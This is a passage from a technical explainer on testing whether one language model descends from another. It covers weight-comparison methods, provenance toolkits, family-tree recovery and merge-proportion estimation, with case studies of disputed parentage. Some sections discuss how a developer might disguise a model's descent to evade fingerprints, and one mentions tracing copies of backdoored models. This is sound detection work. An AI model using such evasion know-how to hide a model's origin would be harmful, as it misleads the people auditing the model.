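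When Reflection 70B was released in September 2024, its developers reported exceptional benchmark scores and said they had fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 3.1. Independent testers could not reproduce the scores, and people who compared the weights found that they looked closer to those of the older Llama 3. The developers blamed a faulty upload, as IplanRio would two years later, but new uploads didn't restore the original results. Some users also found that a hosted version identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. They suspected that it was forwarding their questions to Claude, which the developers denied. The model could also have used that name because its training data contained Claude's answers, so the name alone doesn't show that questions were forwarded.

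### What settled each case

| Case | What raised the suspicion | What settled the parentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V | Matching code and an unusual ability | Admission by members of the team |
| Reflection 70B | Scores that testers couldn't reproduce | Weight comparisons pointed to Llama 3; the hosted version remained disputed |
| Pangu Pro MoE | A correlation of 0.927 | Nothing so far |
| Solar Open 100B | A LayerNorm cosine of 96.8% | Upstage's training records |
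| Composer 2 | A model ID in network traffic | Cursor's admission and Moonshot's confirmation |
| Rio 3.5 | Identity answers and a weight test | The weight test, then IplanRio's admission |
| Quasar 438B | Later publicity | The company's own earlier page |

Admissions appear most often, but each followed outside evidence. Cursor's model ID and Nex-AGI's weight test were specific enough that a denial would have needed a detailed explanation. The correlation in the Pangu case left Huawei more room to deny the claim, which it did. The precision of evidence may therefore matter as much for its effect on the accused as for its statistical strength.

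Companies usually admit to less than they are accused of. IplanRio confirmed the merge but maintained that a distilled model existed. Cursor confirmed the base but gave a compute share that nobody else can check. Each company conceded what outsiders could already see or would soon have been able to see. An admission is therefore much better evidence for what the company concedes than for its accompanying explanation.

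Anyone with the files can show that two models share weights, but it is much harder to show from the finished weights alone that a model has no hidden parent, because the accuser can always suggest another candidate or a better disguise. The developer can show it with early checkpoints and logs, which nobody else has. A developer who expects to claim that a model was trained from scratch would do well to keep some of those checkpoints and record signed digests of them in a public log during training. The digests take up almost no space and reveal nothing about the weights until the developer chooses to release the checkpoints.

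## Testing from the weights whether one model descends from another

Nex-AGI could test Rio with simple subtraction because it knew both models that had gone into Rio. More often, an investigator has one suspect model and one possible parent, and wants to know whether the suspect was trained starting from the possible parent's weights. Researchers have proposed several measurements for this since 2023, and in 2026 two free tools combined some of them into a single score.

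### Why descent leaves a trace

Developers start training a new model from random weights. If two teams follow the same recipe with different random numbers, their models may answer alike, but their weights will be unrelated. A feature in row 12 of one model's tensor may be in row 3,051 of the other's, or spread over many rows. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually adjusts them only slightly.

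Suppose fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to the original weights, and the change is ε times as long as they are. The cosine between the old and new weights is then

cosine = 1/√(1 + ε²)

so a change of 10% leaves it at 0.995. The right angle is a reasonable assumption, because two unrelated directions among billions of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Reinforcement learning seems to disturb the weights even less. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's weights, although all of them were trainable. The paper also finds that the main directions in the output layer stay largely the same between base models and their chat versions.

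### The cosine of all the weights

The most direct measurement puts every weight of a model into one long list and calculates the cosine between two models' lists.

*Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had made from it. The similarities ranged from 99.58% to 99.98%, or changes of about 2% to 9% by the formula above. The ten included a model with an adapter folded in, one that also handles images and two with extra training in Chinese. Four independently trained models of the same size scored between 0.95% and 1.51%.

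Chance alone would give about 0.001% for a model of this size. The rest of the score probably comes from weights that are positive in nearly every model, such as the LayerNorm multipliers that misled Solar's accuser. These weights make little difference here because the real relatives all score above 99%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove the resemblance by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with a penalty for staying similar to the original. When the cosine similarity had fallen to 97%, the model averaged 40 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63 for an ordinary fine-tune. At 87%, it scored close to chance. They conclude that a model can hardly lose the resemblance and keep its abilities.

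That conclusion is too strong for models that have been trained much further. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of only 0.51 between Llama 2 and Llemma-7B, a mathematics model descended from it. The cosine also requires tensors of the same shape, and reordering a model's features lowers it sharply without changing the model's answers. A high cosine is therefore much more informative about descent than a low one.

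### The spread of the weights in each layer

A cruder measurement survives more changes. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the paper behind the Pangu dispute, calculate one number for each attention matrix:

σ_l = standard deviation of all the weights in the matrix at layer l

This gives each model a curve of σ against depth. They rescale the two models' curves to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and calculate their correlation. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curve to match the length of the other's. They do this for each of the four kinds of attention matrix (query, key, value and output) and average the results.

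The order of the weights doesn't affect their standard deviation, and the rescaling removes any uniform change in their size. Yoon and colleagues found nearly identical curves for Llama-3.1-70B and a fine-tune by NVIDIA. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, a change that defeats a direct comparison of all the weights.

Each curve reduces millions of weights per layer to a few dozen numbers, and unrelated models often have similar curves. Across twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, although developers usually train different sizes separately. Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is only slightly above that range.

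### Norm layers and embeddings

LayerNorm multipliers and similar short lists of weights change little even in heavy training, and they are small enough for software to read in full. The Solar case showed that software must subtract their mean before comparing them. Yoon and colleagues avoid them because such weights are easy to alter deliberately.

Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Software can compare the lengths of these lists, or the angles between them. For tokens i and j with embeddings e_i and e_j, it calculates

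s_ij = cos(e_i, e_j)

within each model, and then checks whether the two models have similar values of s. Reordering the features changes neither the lengths nor the angles. Both measures can also cope with an enlarged vocabulary, as long as the models still have enough tokens in common.

However, the language a model is trained on also shapes these numbers. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are likely to be close together in any model trained on English, and common words differ from rare ones in similar ways. Two independent models can therefore have similar numbers, so testers need to compare a score with those of model pairs known to be unrelated.

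### Singular values

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping its rows doesn't change the singular values, but the cosine between the original and swapped matrices, each written out as a list, is zero.

Wang and colleagues apply this to products of attention matrices, W_q W_kᵀ and W_v W_o. Some changes to the individual matrices leave a model's answers unchanged because they cancel in these products. For each layer, the method, GhostSpec, works as follows:

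1. It calculates the singular values of both products and keeps only the largest, which fine-tuning disturbs least.
2. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
3. It calculates the average squared difference from the other model's values, d = (1/r) Σ(a_i − b_i)², where r is the number of values it kept.

If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm matches each layer of the shorter model with one in the longer model. It keeps the layers in order and adds a penalty for each layer it skips. A final formula turns the average distance into a similarity score.

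Wang and colleagues compared this score with the plain cosine for several relatives of Llama-2-7B:

| Model | How it relates to Llama-2-7B | Cosine | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma-7B | Long continued training | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Rearranged copy | Same answers, features reordered | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Pruned and retrained | 0 | 0.889 |
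| Camelidae-8x7B | Expanded into a mixture of experts | 0.020 | 0.976 |
| OPT-6.7B | Unrelated | 0 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated | 0 | 0 |

The rearranged copy has exactly the same singular values as the original, so 0.976 is effectively the highest possible score. Sheared-Llama's cosine score is presumably zero only because the shapes don't match. OPT's score of 0.503 shows that unrelated models can get middling scores.

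GhostSpec reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed relatives and false matches) of 0.987 on all 55 test pairs, which corresponds to one error. But Wang and colleagues used those same pairs to choose the threshold for calling two models related, so the method may do worse on new pairs. They also tested Pangu Pro MoE and found it most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and one of that model's fine-tunes. They treat this as a possible link that needs further evidence.

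In 2023, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had combined similar products with the embeddings of rare tokens. *HuRef*, the revised version of their paper, turns the result into a picture of a dog, so that a company can publish a fingerprint without revealing its weights. Related models produce similar dogs, although the image generator sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models too. They report that 94.74% of answers were correct in a test with 72 people.

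*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes running both models on the same text and comparing the activations in their layers. This is slower, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it barely separated models related to Mistral-7B from unrelated ones. A merge that included Mistral scored 0.854 for similarity to Mistral-7B, and an unrelated Yi model scored 0.830.

### A test with a known error rate

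None of these scores shows how often unrelated models would match as closely by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started training from independent random weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true.

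The method relies on the hidden units in a feed-forward layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model. Their order is arbitrary. Shuffling them, together with the weights attached to them, gives a model with the same answers that training could just as easily have produced. To compare models A and B, the software:

1. measures how similar A's weights are to B's;
2. makes T shuffled copies of A;
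3. counts the copies that are at least as similar to B as A is.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (T + 1)

If the models are unrelated, A in its original unit order is no more likely to match B than any shuffled copy is, so every rank is equally likely. If B descends from A, each unit in B still resembles the unit in the same position in A, so A should match B more closely than every shuffled copy does. With 99 copies, that gives a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible.

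A faster version avoids making copies. It pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B, using each unit once, and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. The check gives a p-value for each layer. Fisher's method combines the p-values from L layers by calculating −2 Σ ln p_l and comparing it with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

The p-value is exact if the distribution of model A's random starting weights doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, and if training treats all hidden units alike. Standard training methods meet the second condition, but a method that gave the first hundred units a higher learning rate would not. The test makes no assumption about the training data or what B's developer did. Both models must have the same architecture.

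Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, including pairs with Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training. Unrelated pairs had unremarkable p-values, such as 0.36 for Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA.

Zhu and colleagues ran a harder check on two models with the OLMo architecture, which they trained on the same data, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. They ran four versions of the test at four points in training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, at 0.027, which is about what chance predicts. Similar data and methods therefore don't seem to produce false matches in this test, whereas such matches are a serious worry with the per-layer curves.

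A known error rate also makes large searches practical. Comparing 2.9 million models with 150 possible parents takes about 435 million tests. If the hub accepted only p-values below 10⁻¹², it would expect less than one false match, and the related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment would still fall well below that threshold. This calculation assumes that the test's assumptions hold for every model.

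A high p-value doesn't prove independence, because shuffling a derived model's units can also produce one. Zhu and colleagues have a second version of the test that handles shuffled units and models of different shapes. Llama-type feed-forward layers contain two matrices whose rows must be in the same order as each other for the layer to work. The test matches the two models' units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units doesn't affect whether they agree.

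This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It can also compare individual layers, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported the release of Cisco's kit in April. The kit can compare two models, or compare one with a database of about 150 base models. It works in two stages. The first looks only at architecture, and if that doesn't settle the matter, the second calculates five signals from the weights:

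- the geometry of the token embeddings;
- the distribution of their lengths;
- the weights of the norm layers;
- a curve showing how the size of the weights varies with depth;
- the cosine between sampled weights in matching layers.

The kit combines these into one score and treats 0.70 or more as a match. It also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer.

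Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated model pairs, many of them chosen to be difficult. The kit misclassified four of the 111 pairs. Help Net Security reported 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which corresponds to three missed relatives and one false match.

According to Cisco, all four errors involved extreme changes to a model, such as distilling a 12-layer model into four layers of half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary before continuing its training in a specialist field. This explains the three misses well, but not the false match, because neither of those two models descends from the other.

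The first stage is the kit's weakest point. Cisco writes that two models with identical architecture specifications can be "confidently classified as related". Zhu and colleagues' 21 models all had the Llama-7B architecture, so a rule based on architecture alone would have classified all 210 pairs as related and been wrong about 141. The rule would also have failed on their two OLMo models.

Cisco explains that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. The kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, so the first stage must send at least some models with the same general design to the second. The first stage may also require details such as the maximum text length to match. But a developer who copies another company's configuration file and trains from scratch could match every detail, so anyone planning to act on a result should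 check that it came from the weights.

### modelDNA and LineageBench

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA downloads only a sample of each model's weights. It picks which positions to sample based on the layer number and the tensor's role, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. The cosine similarity between two models over about half a million sampled weights is a good estimate of their similarity over all the weights, with a typical error of about 0.0014 for unrelated models.

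Bin Adil and Aamir combine that cosine with the per-layer curves, the norm weights and singular values. The result is a probability and one of eight verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The weights match |
| Quantized copy | The same weights at lower precision |
| Fine-tune | A modest change from one parent |
| Same lineage | Heavier further training |
| Likely merge | Strong matches with two different families |
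| Same family, unresolved | Suggestive evidence, with a probability of 0.50–0.90, or a tie between close relatives |
| No match | Nothing in the database fits |
| Insufficient | Too little evidence to decide |

modelDNA and Cisco's kit differ in what they do when a signal is unavailable, for example because the tensors have different shapes. Cisco's kit leaves the signal out and gives the others more weight. modelDNA fills in the average value for unrelated models, which pulls the result away from a match. The second approach misses more relatives but is less likely to base an accusation on one or two weak signals.

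To test the tool, Bin Adil and Aamir built LineageBench from 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage outside the `base_model` field. Thirteen counted towards the score, and the tool ranked the right parent first for all of them. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave any of 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no result fell in the unresolved band, but the 0.66 result did.

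A tool with a 2.8% rate of false matches would still get all 107 results right about one time in 20. A tool that missed about 20% of true parents would also have about a one-in-20 chance of getting 13 correct results in a row. The real uncertainty is greater because the 107 pairs reuse the same few models. The probabilities the formula gives are also rough, because Bin Adil and Aamir fitted it on artificial examples.

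modelDNA gave some models the wrong verdict even though it traced them correctly. It labelled Nous-Hermes, a Llama 2 fine-tune, a quantized copy because the weights had changed so little (a cosine of 0.9998). It labelled AlphaMonarch-7B, a merge, "same family, unresolved" because all its ancestors were Mistral models. A separate modelDNA function, covered in a later section, looks for the models that went into a merge.

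### Quantized files and adapters

modelDNA can also read GGUF files. It converts the sampled blocks back to ordinary numbers and reverses the reordering of rows that conversion introduces for Llama-type models. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B. The cosine was 0.998 with the full-precision parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape, so the family was beyond reasonable doubt.

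But a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to a change of about 6%, and Zeng and colleagues' LLaMA descendants had changed by 2% to 9%, so the cosine alone can't show whether rounding or training caused the difference. modelDNA therefore labels such a file a fine-tune and notes that it may be a quantized copy.

Someone who finds an unlabelled 4-bit file may want to know whether it is Larch-7B or a fine-tune with the safety training removed. They could quantize Larch-7B with the program and settings that they think produced the file. If the weights match exactly, the file is a plain quantization of Larch-7B. If they don't, the settings may have been wrong, or the file may come from a fine-tune.

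Whether an adapter can be compared this way depends on whether someone has merged it into a base model. Larch-Law-LoRA contains only the matrices B and A, so it has nothing to compare with Larch-7B's weights. Adding it to a candidate base and testing the result would be circular, because the result would resemble whichever base the investigator chose. It may help instead to measure how the adapter changes each candidate's performance. In Kawamoto and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, adapters greatly improved their own base and hardly affected the others.

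Once the firm has merged the adapter into the base model, Larch-Law-7B is an ordinary full-size model and the usual tests apply. Zeng and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 99.95% between LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-LoRA, another model with a merged adapter.

Subtracting Larch-7B's weights would reveal more, because the difference in each adapted matrix is (α/r)BA, which has at most 16 nonzero singular values at rank 16. With full fine-tuning, the difference for a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have up to 4,096. Rounding adds many tiny singular values, but the 16 large ones should stand out unless the adapter made very small changes. The matrices that the firm didn't adapt would be identical to Larch-7B's.

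### Relatives that the tests miss

Tests that compare layers by position, such as layer 20 with layer 20, fail when the number of layers has changed. For example, modelDNA returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, along with a note about the layer counts. Wang and colleagues' alignment and Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison are better suited to such models.

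After a layer's width is pruned, its rows no longer line up simply with the parent's, though enough of the original structure may survive for those two methods to work. Rebuilding the vocabulary mainly weakens the embedding signals. If a developer makes several such changes and then trains for a long time, less of the original remains to measure.

A distilled student that started from random weights, such as Larch-Mini-1B, has no inherited weights for a test to detect. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher, but Cisco counts the two as linked, so the same "independent" result can be correct under the first definition and a missed link under the second. A test may still find the link if the student inherited some of its teacher's layers. For example, Zhu and colleagues' test linked DistilGPT-2 to GPT-2 with a value of about 10⁻⁶³.

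Investigators who suspect distillation have to examine the models' answers, which the section on outputs covers.

### False accusations and deliberate disguise

Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold to avoid false accusations like the one against Upstage, accepting that they would miss some related models. modelDNA reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model, and shows how unrelated models score on the same measurement.

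The risk of a false match grows when a tool compares one model with many. Cisco's kit wrongly matched one of 56 unrelated pairs. If that rate applied independently to each of 150 comparisons in a scan, 93% of models trained from scratch would be wrongly matched to at least one other model. The real rate must be far lower, since Cisco chose difficult pairs and most models in the database look nothing alike. But a threshold that works for a single comparison may be too low for a search.

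A security team looking for copies of a backdoored model can reasonably use a lower threshold, because it first inspects the matches privately.

Descent is easier to test when nobody is trying to hide it. Bin Adil and Aamir point to published attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim that their own tool would withstand extensive retraining. Wang and colleagues tried to train a small Llama model away from its original singular values and found this difficult to do without damaging performance, which is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack on one model.

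Using several kinds of measurement makes it harder to disguise a model's descent, since a change that defeats one may leave another intact. For example, a low cosine similarity between two models' weights alongside nearly identical singular values is suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces that combination. A "no match" result is reasonable evidence that a hobbyist's carelessly labelled upload does not descend from the suspected parent, but it is much weaker evidence if the model comes from a company that had the skill and a motive to hide the parent.

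## Finding the parent, the order of descent and the recipe of a merge

A similarity score is the same in both directions. If Larch-7B and Larch-Chat-7B have a cosine similarity of 0.998, an investigator learns that they are related but not which came first, and both could be fine-tunes of a third model. Direction matters because a child can inherit a flaw from its parent, but not the reverse.

### Distance for the links, outliers for the direction

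In 2024, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* introduced MoTHer, a method that arranges models into family trees using little more than their weights. It works in four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every two models, averaged over their layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of generations separating two models.
2. Use the distances to sort the models into families.
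3. Calculate the kurtosis of each model's weights, which is high when a few weights lie far from the rest. For weights w with mean μ, it is the average of (w − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (w − μ)².
4. Add a penalty to every link that runs the wrong way according to kurtosis, then find the tree with the smallest total. Computer scientists call this a minimum directed spanning tree.

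The third step relies on the observation that kurtosis rose while models learned general abilities in pretraining and fell while they specialised in fine-tuning. Of two fine-tunes, the one with the higher kurtosis should therefore be the parent. Because the direction of change depends on the kind of training, the user has to tell the software which kind each model had.

If developers have folded adapters into the models' weights, MoTHer uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights instead of the distance between them. With rank-16 adapters, that rank is at most 16 between parent and child but can reach 32 between siblings.

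The researchers trained over 500 image classifiers for their tests. In groups of 105, MoTHer found the right parent for 94% of the fully fine-tuned models and 96–100% of those with adapters. It also correctly identified three of the four links between five versions of Stable Diffusion, but it made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

MoTHer did much worse on other people's public language models. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Witness Overlap* that kurtosis gave the right direction for 74.4% of parent–child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

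### Upload times and common patterns

For their Model Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues instead inferred the direction of descent from upload times, since a parent nearly always appears on Hugging Face before its child. Their method goes through the models from oldest to newest and applies a few rules based on common practices there.

Ruling out exact copies and quantized models as parents prevents many mistakes, because a 4-bit copy of Larch-7B is about as close to Larch-7B's children as Larch-7B itself is. Also, 99.41% of the quantized models on the hub have no children.

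For other models, the software looks at the five nearest neighbours and distinguishes two patterns. If Fernhill publishes a checkpoint every day, each one's weights are closest to those from the days just before and after. Horwitz and colleagues call this a snake, and the parent is the nearest earlier model. If someone fine-tunes Larch-7B twenty times with slightly different settings, the results may be closer to each other than to Larch-7B. This is a fan, and the parent is the oldest of the near neighbours. The software tells the two patterns apart by checking whether models with similar weights are also close in time.

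Comparing only 100 neurons per model was usually enough. The table gives the share of links each method recovered in three families from Hugging Face:

| Family | MoTHer | Model Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

The rule about quantized models mattered most for the Llama family, where accuracy fell to 37% without it. Dropping the rule about exact copies lowered accuracy for both language models but raised it for Stable Diffusion, from 85% to 89%.

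Upload times can give the wrong order of descent. If Fernhill deleted Larch-7B and uploaded it again, all its existing children would appear older than their parent, and the method could not link them to it. The test families were also smaller than real ones, because the researchers kept at most three childless models per parent to limit downloads.

The answer key came mostly from parents that publishers had declared, and some of those declarations may be wrong. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) audited 101 declared parents on Hugging Face with a new distance measure that works across architectures and tokenizers. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.571 for unrelated ones, but it doesn't show which model descends from the other. Two models appeared unrelated to their declared parents.

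Ritch also found models that were related to the declared parent but much closer to another model. One project declared Qwen3-1.7B, the chat version, as the parent of eight models. Their distance from it was 0.287, while their distance from Qwen3-1.7B-Base was at most 0.004. Conversely, the weights of a model called Qwen3-1.7B-Base-pruned-medium matched the chat version almost exactly. Ritch does not call these labels false, but a publisher could easily confuse two names that differ by one word.

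Calculating the distance between every pair of 1,000 models with eight billion weights each would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting downloads. A hub could afford to audit its more popular models this way.

### A third model as a witness

Li and colleagues determine direction from the weights by adding a third model of the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose the models have only two weights:

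- Larch-7B: (0, 0)
- Larch-Chat-7B: (1, 0)
- Larch-Code-7B, the witness: (0, 1)

The directions from Larch-7B to the other two models are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from Larch-Chat-7B to the other two are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71 because both include reversing the chat training. Larch-7B has the lower cosine, so it is the parent.

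More generally, let ρ be the cosine between the changes that produced the child and the witness, and let λ be the size of the child's change divided by the witness's. The cosine is ρ as seen from the parent, and from the child it is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The rule gives the right answer if ρ < λ/2. It can fail if the two fine-tunes moved in similar directions, or if the child changed far less than the witness. A child that changed a tenth as much as the witness has λ = 0.1, so even a ρ of 0.06 would reverse the answer.

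Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families. A single witness gave the right direction in 95.3% of the 1,542 combinations, and all 73 errors occurred in cases where the formula allows them. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the accuracy to 99.4%.

Most of these models descend directly from the family's base model, so the results are weak evidence about longer lines of descent, where the same arithmetic shows that the rule could fail. If the witness is at (1, 1) and is a fine-tune of Larch-Chat-7B, the cosine is 0.71 from Larch-7B and 0 from Larch-Chat-7B, and the rule picks the child as the parent. An investigator who doesn't yet know the family tree can't be sure of avoiding such a witness.

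Telling a parent and child from two siblings was also harder. Accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair, was 82.4%.

### Traces of earlier training

When a model's weights aren't available, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns to given texts, which some APIs return. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the texts in the training set, and a child model should inherit some of that increase from its parent.

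For each task, such as summarising or translating, the software takes 100 examples and calculates the average log-probability per token under two models, f and m. The gain δ(f → m) is m's value minus f's. If f is m's parent, only the task that m's developer added should show a large gain. The main method, TRACE-Edge, therefore scores each possible parent by

s(f → m) = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, |smallest gain|)

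Suppose a developer fine-tunes Larch-7B on mathematics to make Larch-Maths, then fine-tunes that model on summaries to make Larch-Sum. With invented gains, the scores are:

| Possible parent → child | Gain in mathematics | Gain in summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch-Maths → Larch-Sum (true) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larch-7B → Larch-Sum (skips a generation) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Larch-Sum → Larch-Maths (reversed) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

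TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model beats the base by more than a threshold. For each model, it then searches for a parent whose list is the same except for one missing task.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models from Llama and Qwen bases. They compared their methods with a tree based on how often two models predict different next tokens, and with the trivial answer that every model is a child of the base:

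| Method | Right parent, using training examples | Right parent, using similar new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Differences in predictions | 62% | 51% |
| Every model a child of the base | 32% | 32% |

The second column is more realistic for most outsiders, who don't have the training examples. With new examples, the traces of an ancestor's training are the first to become hard to detect. They were visible in 46% of cases, compared with 92% with the original examples. In the trees based on the larger Llama model, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of parents with new examples, which is worse than the trivial answer.

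These figures also depend on the investigator knowing the base model and having every model in the tree and a list of all the tasks. When the weights were available, linking the closest models recovered every connection in the same trees, though not its direction. The gains are therefore most useful for models available only through an API, for example when a company that can supply the training examples wants to check that a contractor fine-tuned the model it was told to use.

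### How merges combine their parents

A family tree gives each model one parent, so it has to leave out one of Larch-Blend-7B's parents. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges. The Model Atlas method allows several parents but copies them from the model card. With one witness, Li and colleagues' method correctly placed merges below their family's base model in about 96–97% of tests, but it doesn't identify the models that were merged.

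An experiment in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* did identify both parents. The researchers averaged three unrelated image models in pairs, fine-tuned the results and compared them with each possible parent. One merge contained equal shares of its parents, but its cosine similarities to them were 0.976 and 0.192, presumably because one parent's weights were much larger. Cosine similarity can therefore identify a merge's parents without showing their proportions.

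To find the proportions, an investigator can use the arithmetic of merging. Linear interpolation is a plain weighted average, like the one behind Rio 3.5. Task arithmetic adds multiples of the parents' task vectors, their differences from the base, to the base. If P₁ and P₂ are the parents, B their common base and M the merge, then

M = B + λ₁(P₁ − B) + λ₂(P₂ − B) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂

This is also a weighted sum in which the shares add up to one, once the base has its own share.

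SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line. If θ is the angle between them and t the chosen position on the arc, then

M = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ]P₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ]P₂

The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more between their weights. At 0.99, the halfway point gives each parent a share of 0.501, almost the same as the 0.5 in a plain average.

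DARE randomly deletes some of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 40%, it divides the rest by 0.6, so a change of 0.03 becomes either 0.05 or 0, with an average of 0.03. The noise in single weights cancels over many weights. TIES removes small changes and, where the parents' changes have opposite signs, keeps only those with the prevailing sign. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that both methods preserve the proportions on average. The argument is stronger for DARE, because TIES makes no random choices and its deviations need not cancel.

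### Recovering the proportions

Because modelDNA samples matching positions, the sampled weights of a merge are the same mixture as the full weights. If y is the merge's sample and xᵢ are the candidates' samples, then

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ

Bin Adil and Aamir report that choosing the shares αᵢ that minimise the squared error (least squares) fails in practice because the parents are almost parallel, so a tiny error in y can change the shares considerably.

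Take two weights from Larch-Blend-7B and its parents:

- Larch-Chat-7B: (1.10, 2.10)
- Larch-Code-7B: (1.00, 2.00)
- their exact average: (1.05, 2.05)
- Larch-Blend-7B as stored, with a rounding error of 0.01 in the first weight: (1.06, 2.05)

The cosine similarity between the two parents is 0.9998. Solving 1.10a + 1.00b = 1.06 and 2.10a + 2.00b = 2.05 gives a = 0.70 and b = 0.29, far from the true shares of 0.50 each.

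Now require the shares to add up to one, so that b = 1 − a. Subtracting Larch-Code-7B from both sides leaves

(0.06, 0.05) ≈ a(0.10, 0.10)

The best fit is a = (0.06 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10) / (0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for Larch-Code-7B. The same rounding error now moves the shares by 0.05 instead of about 0.20. modelDNA samples half a million weights, which averages out most of the remaining error. The constraint helps so much here because the parents differ largely along the direction they share. If they differed only at right angles to that direction, both fits would give almost the same answer.

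With more candidates, the software subtracts one of them, x₀, preferably the common base:

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

If x₀ is the base, the terms on the right are task vectors. These are usually close to perpendicular, so the fit can separate them. Nex-AGI's test of Rio 3.5 used the same calculation with a single task vector.

A good fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge, because any mixture of close relatives resembles the whole family. modelDNA therefore measures how much the mixture reduces the error of the best single candidate. In the small example, the reduction is 89%. Exact merges remove nearly all of the error, and merges fine-tuned afterwards remove about 40%. An ordinary fine-tune that is a sibling of one candidate can reach 25%, so the tool classifies a model as a merge only at 30% or more.

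### Three checks against published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on three models with seven billion weights, all from the Mistral family, whose ancestry was public.

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes with SLERP, in proportions that vary by layer. Its author used one curve for the attention matrices and the reverse curve for the feed-forward matrices. modelDNA recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and the feed-forward curve with a correlation of 0.970. The feed-forward curve deviated most in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical, so no method could determine their shares. The mixture removed 78% of the error, so the tool classified the model as a merge.

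Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes with DARE and TIES. The published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the model ambiguous, because the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error. DARE had deleted 40% of the fine-tuning changes to the weights, which produces noise about 80% as large as the changes themselves. This noise averages out when the software estimates the shares but still counts as error in each weight. Two of the parents also had very similar task vectors (correlation 0.987).

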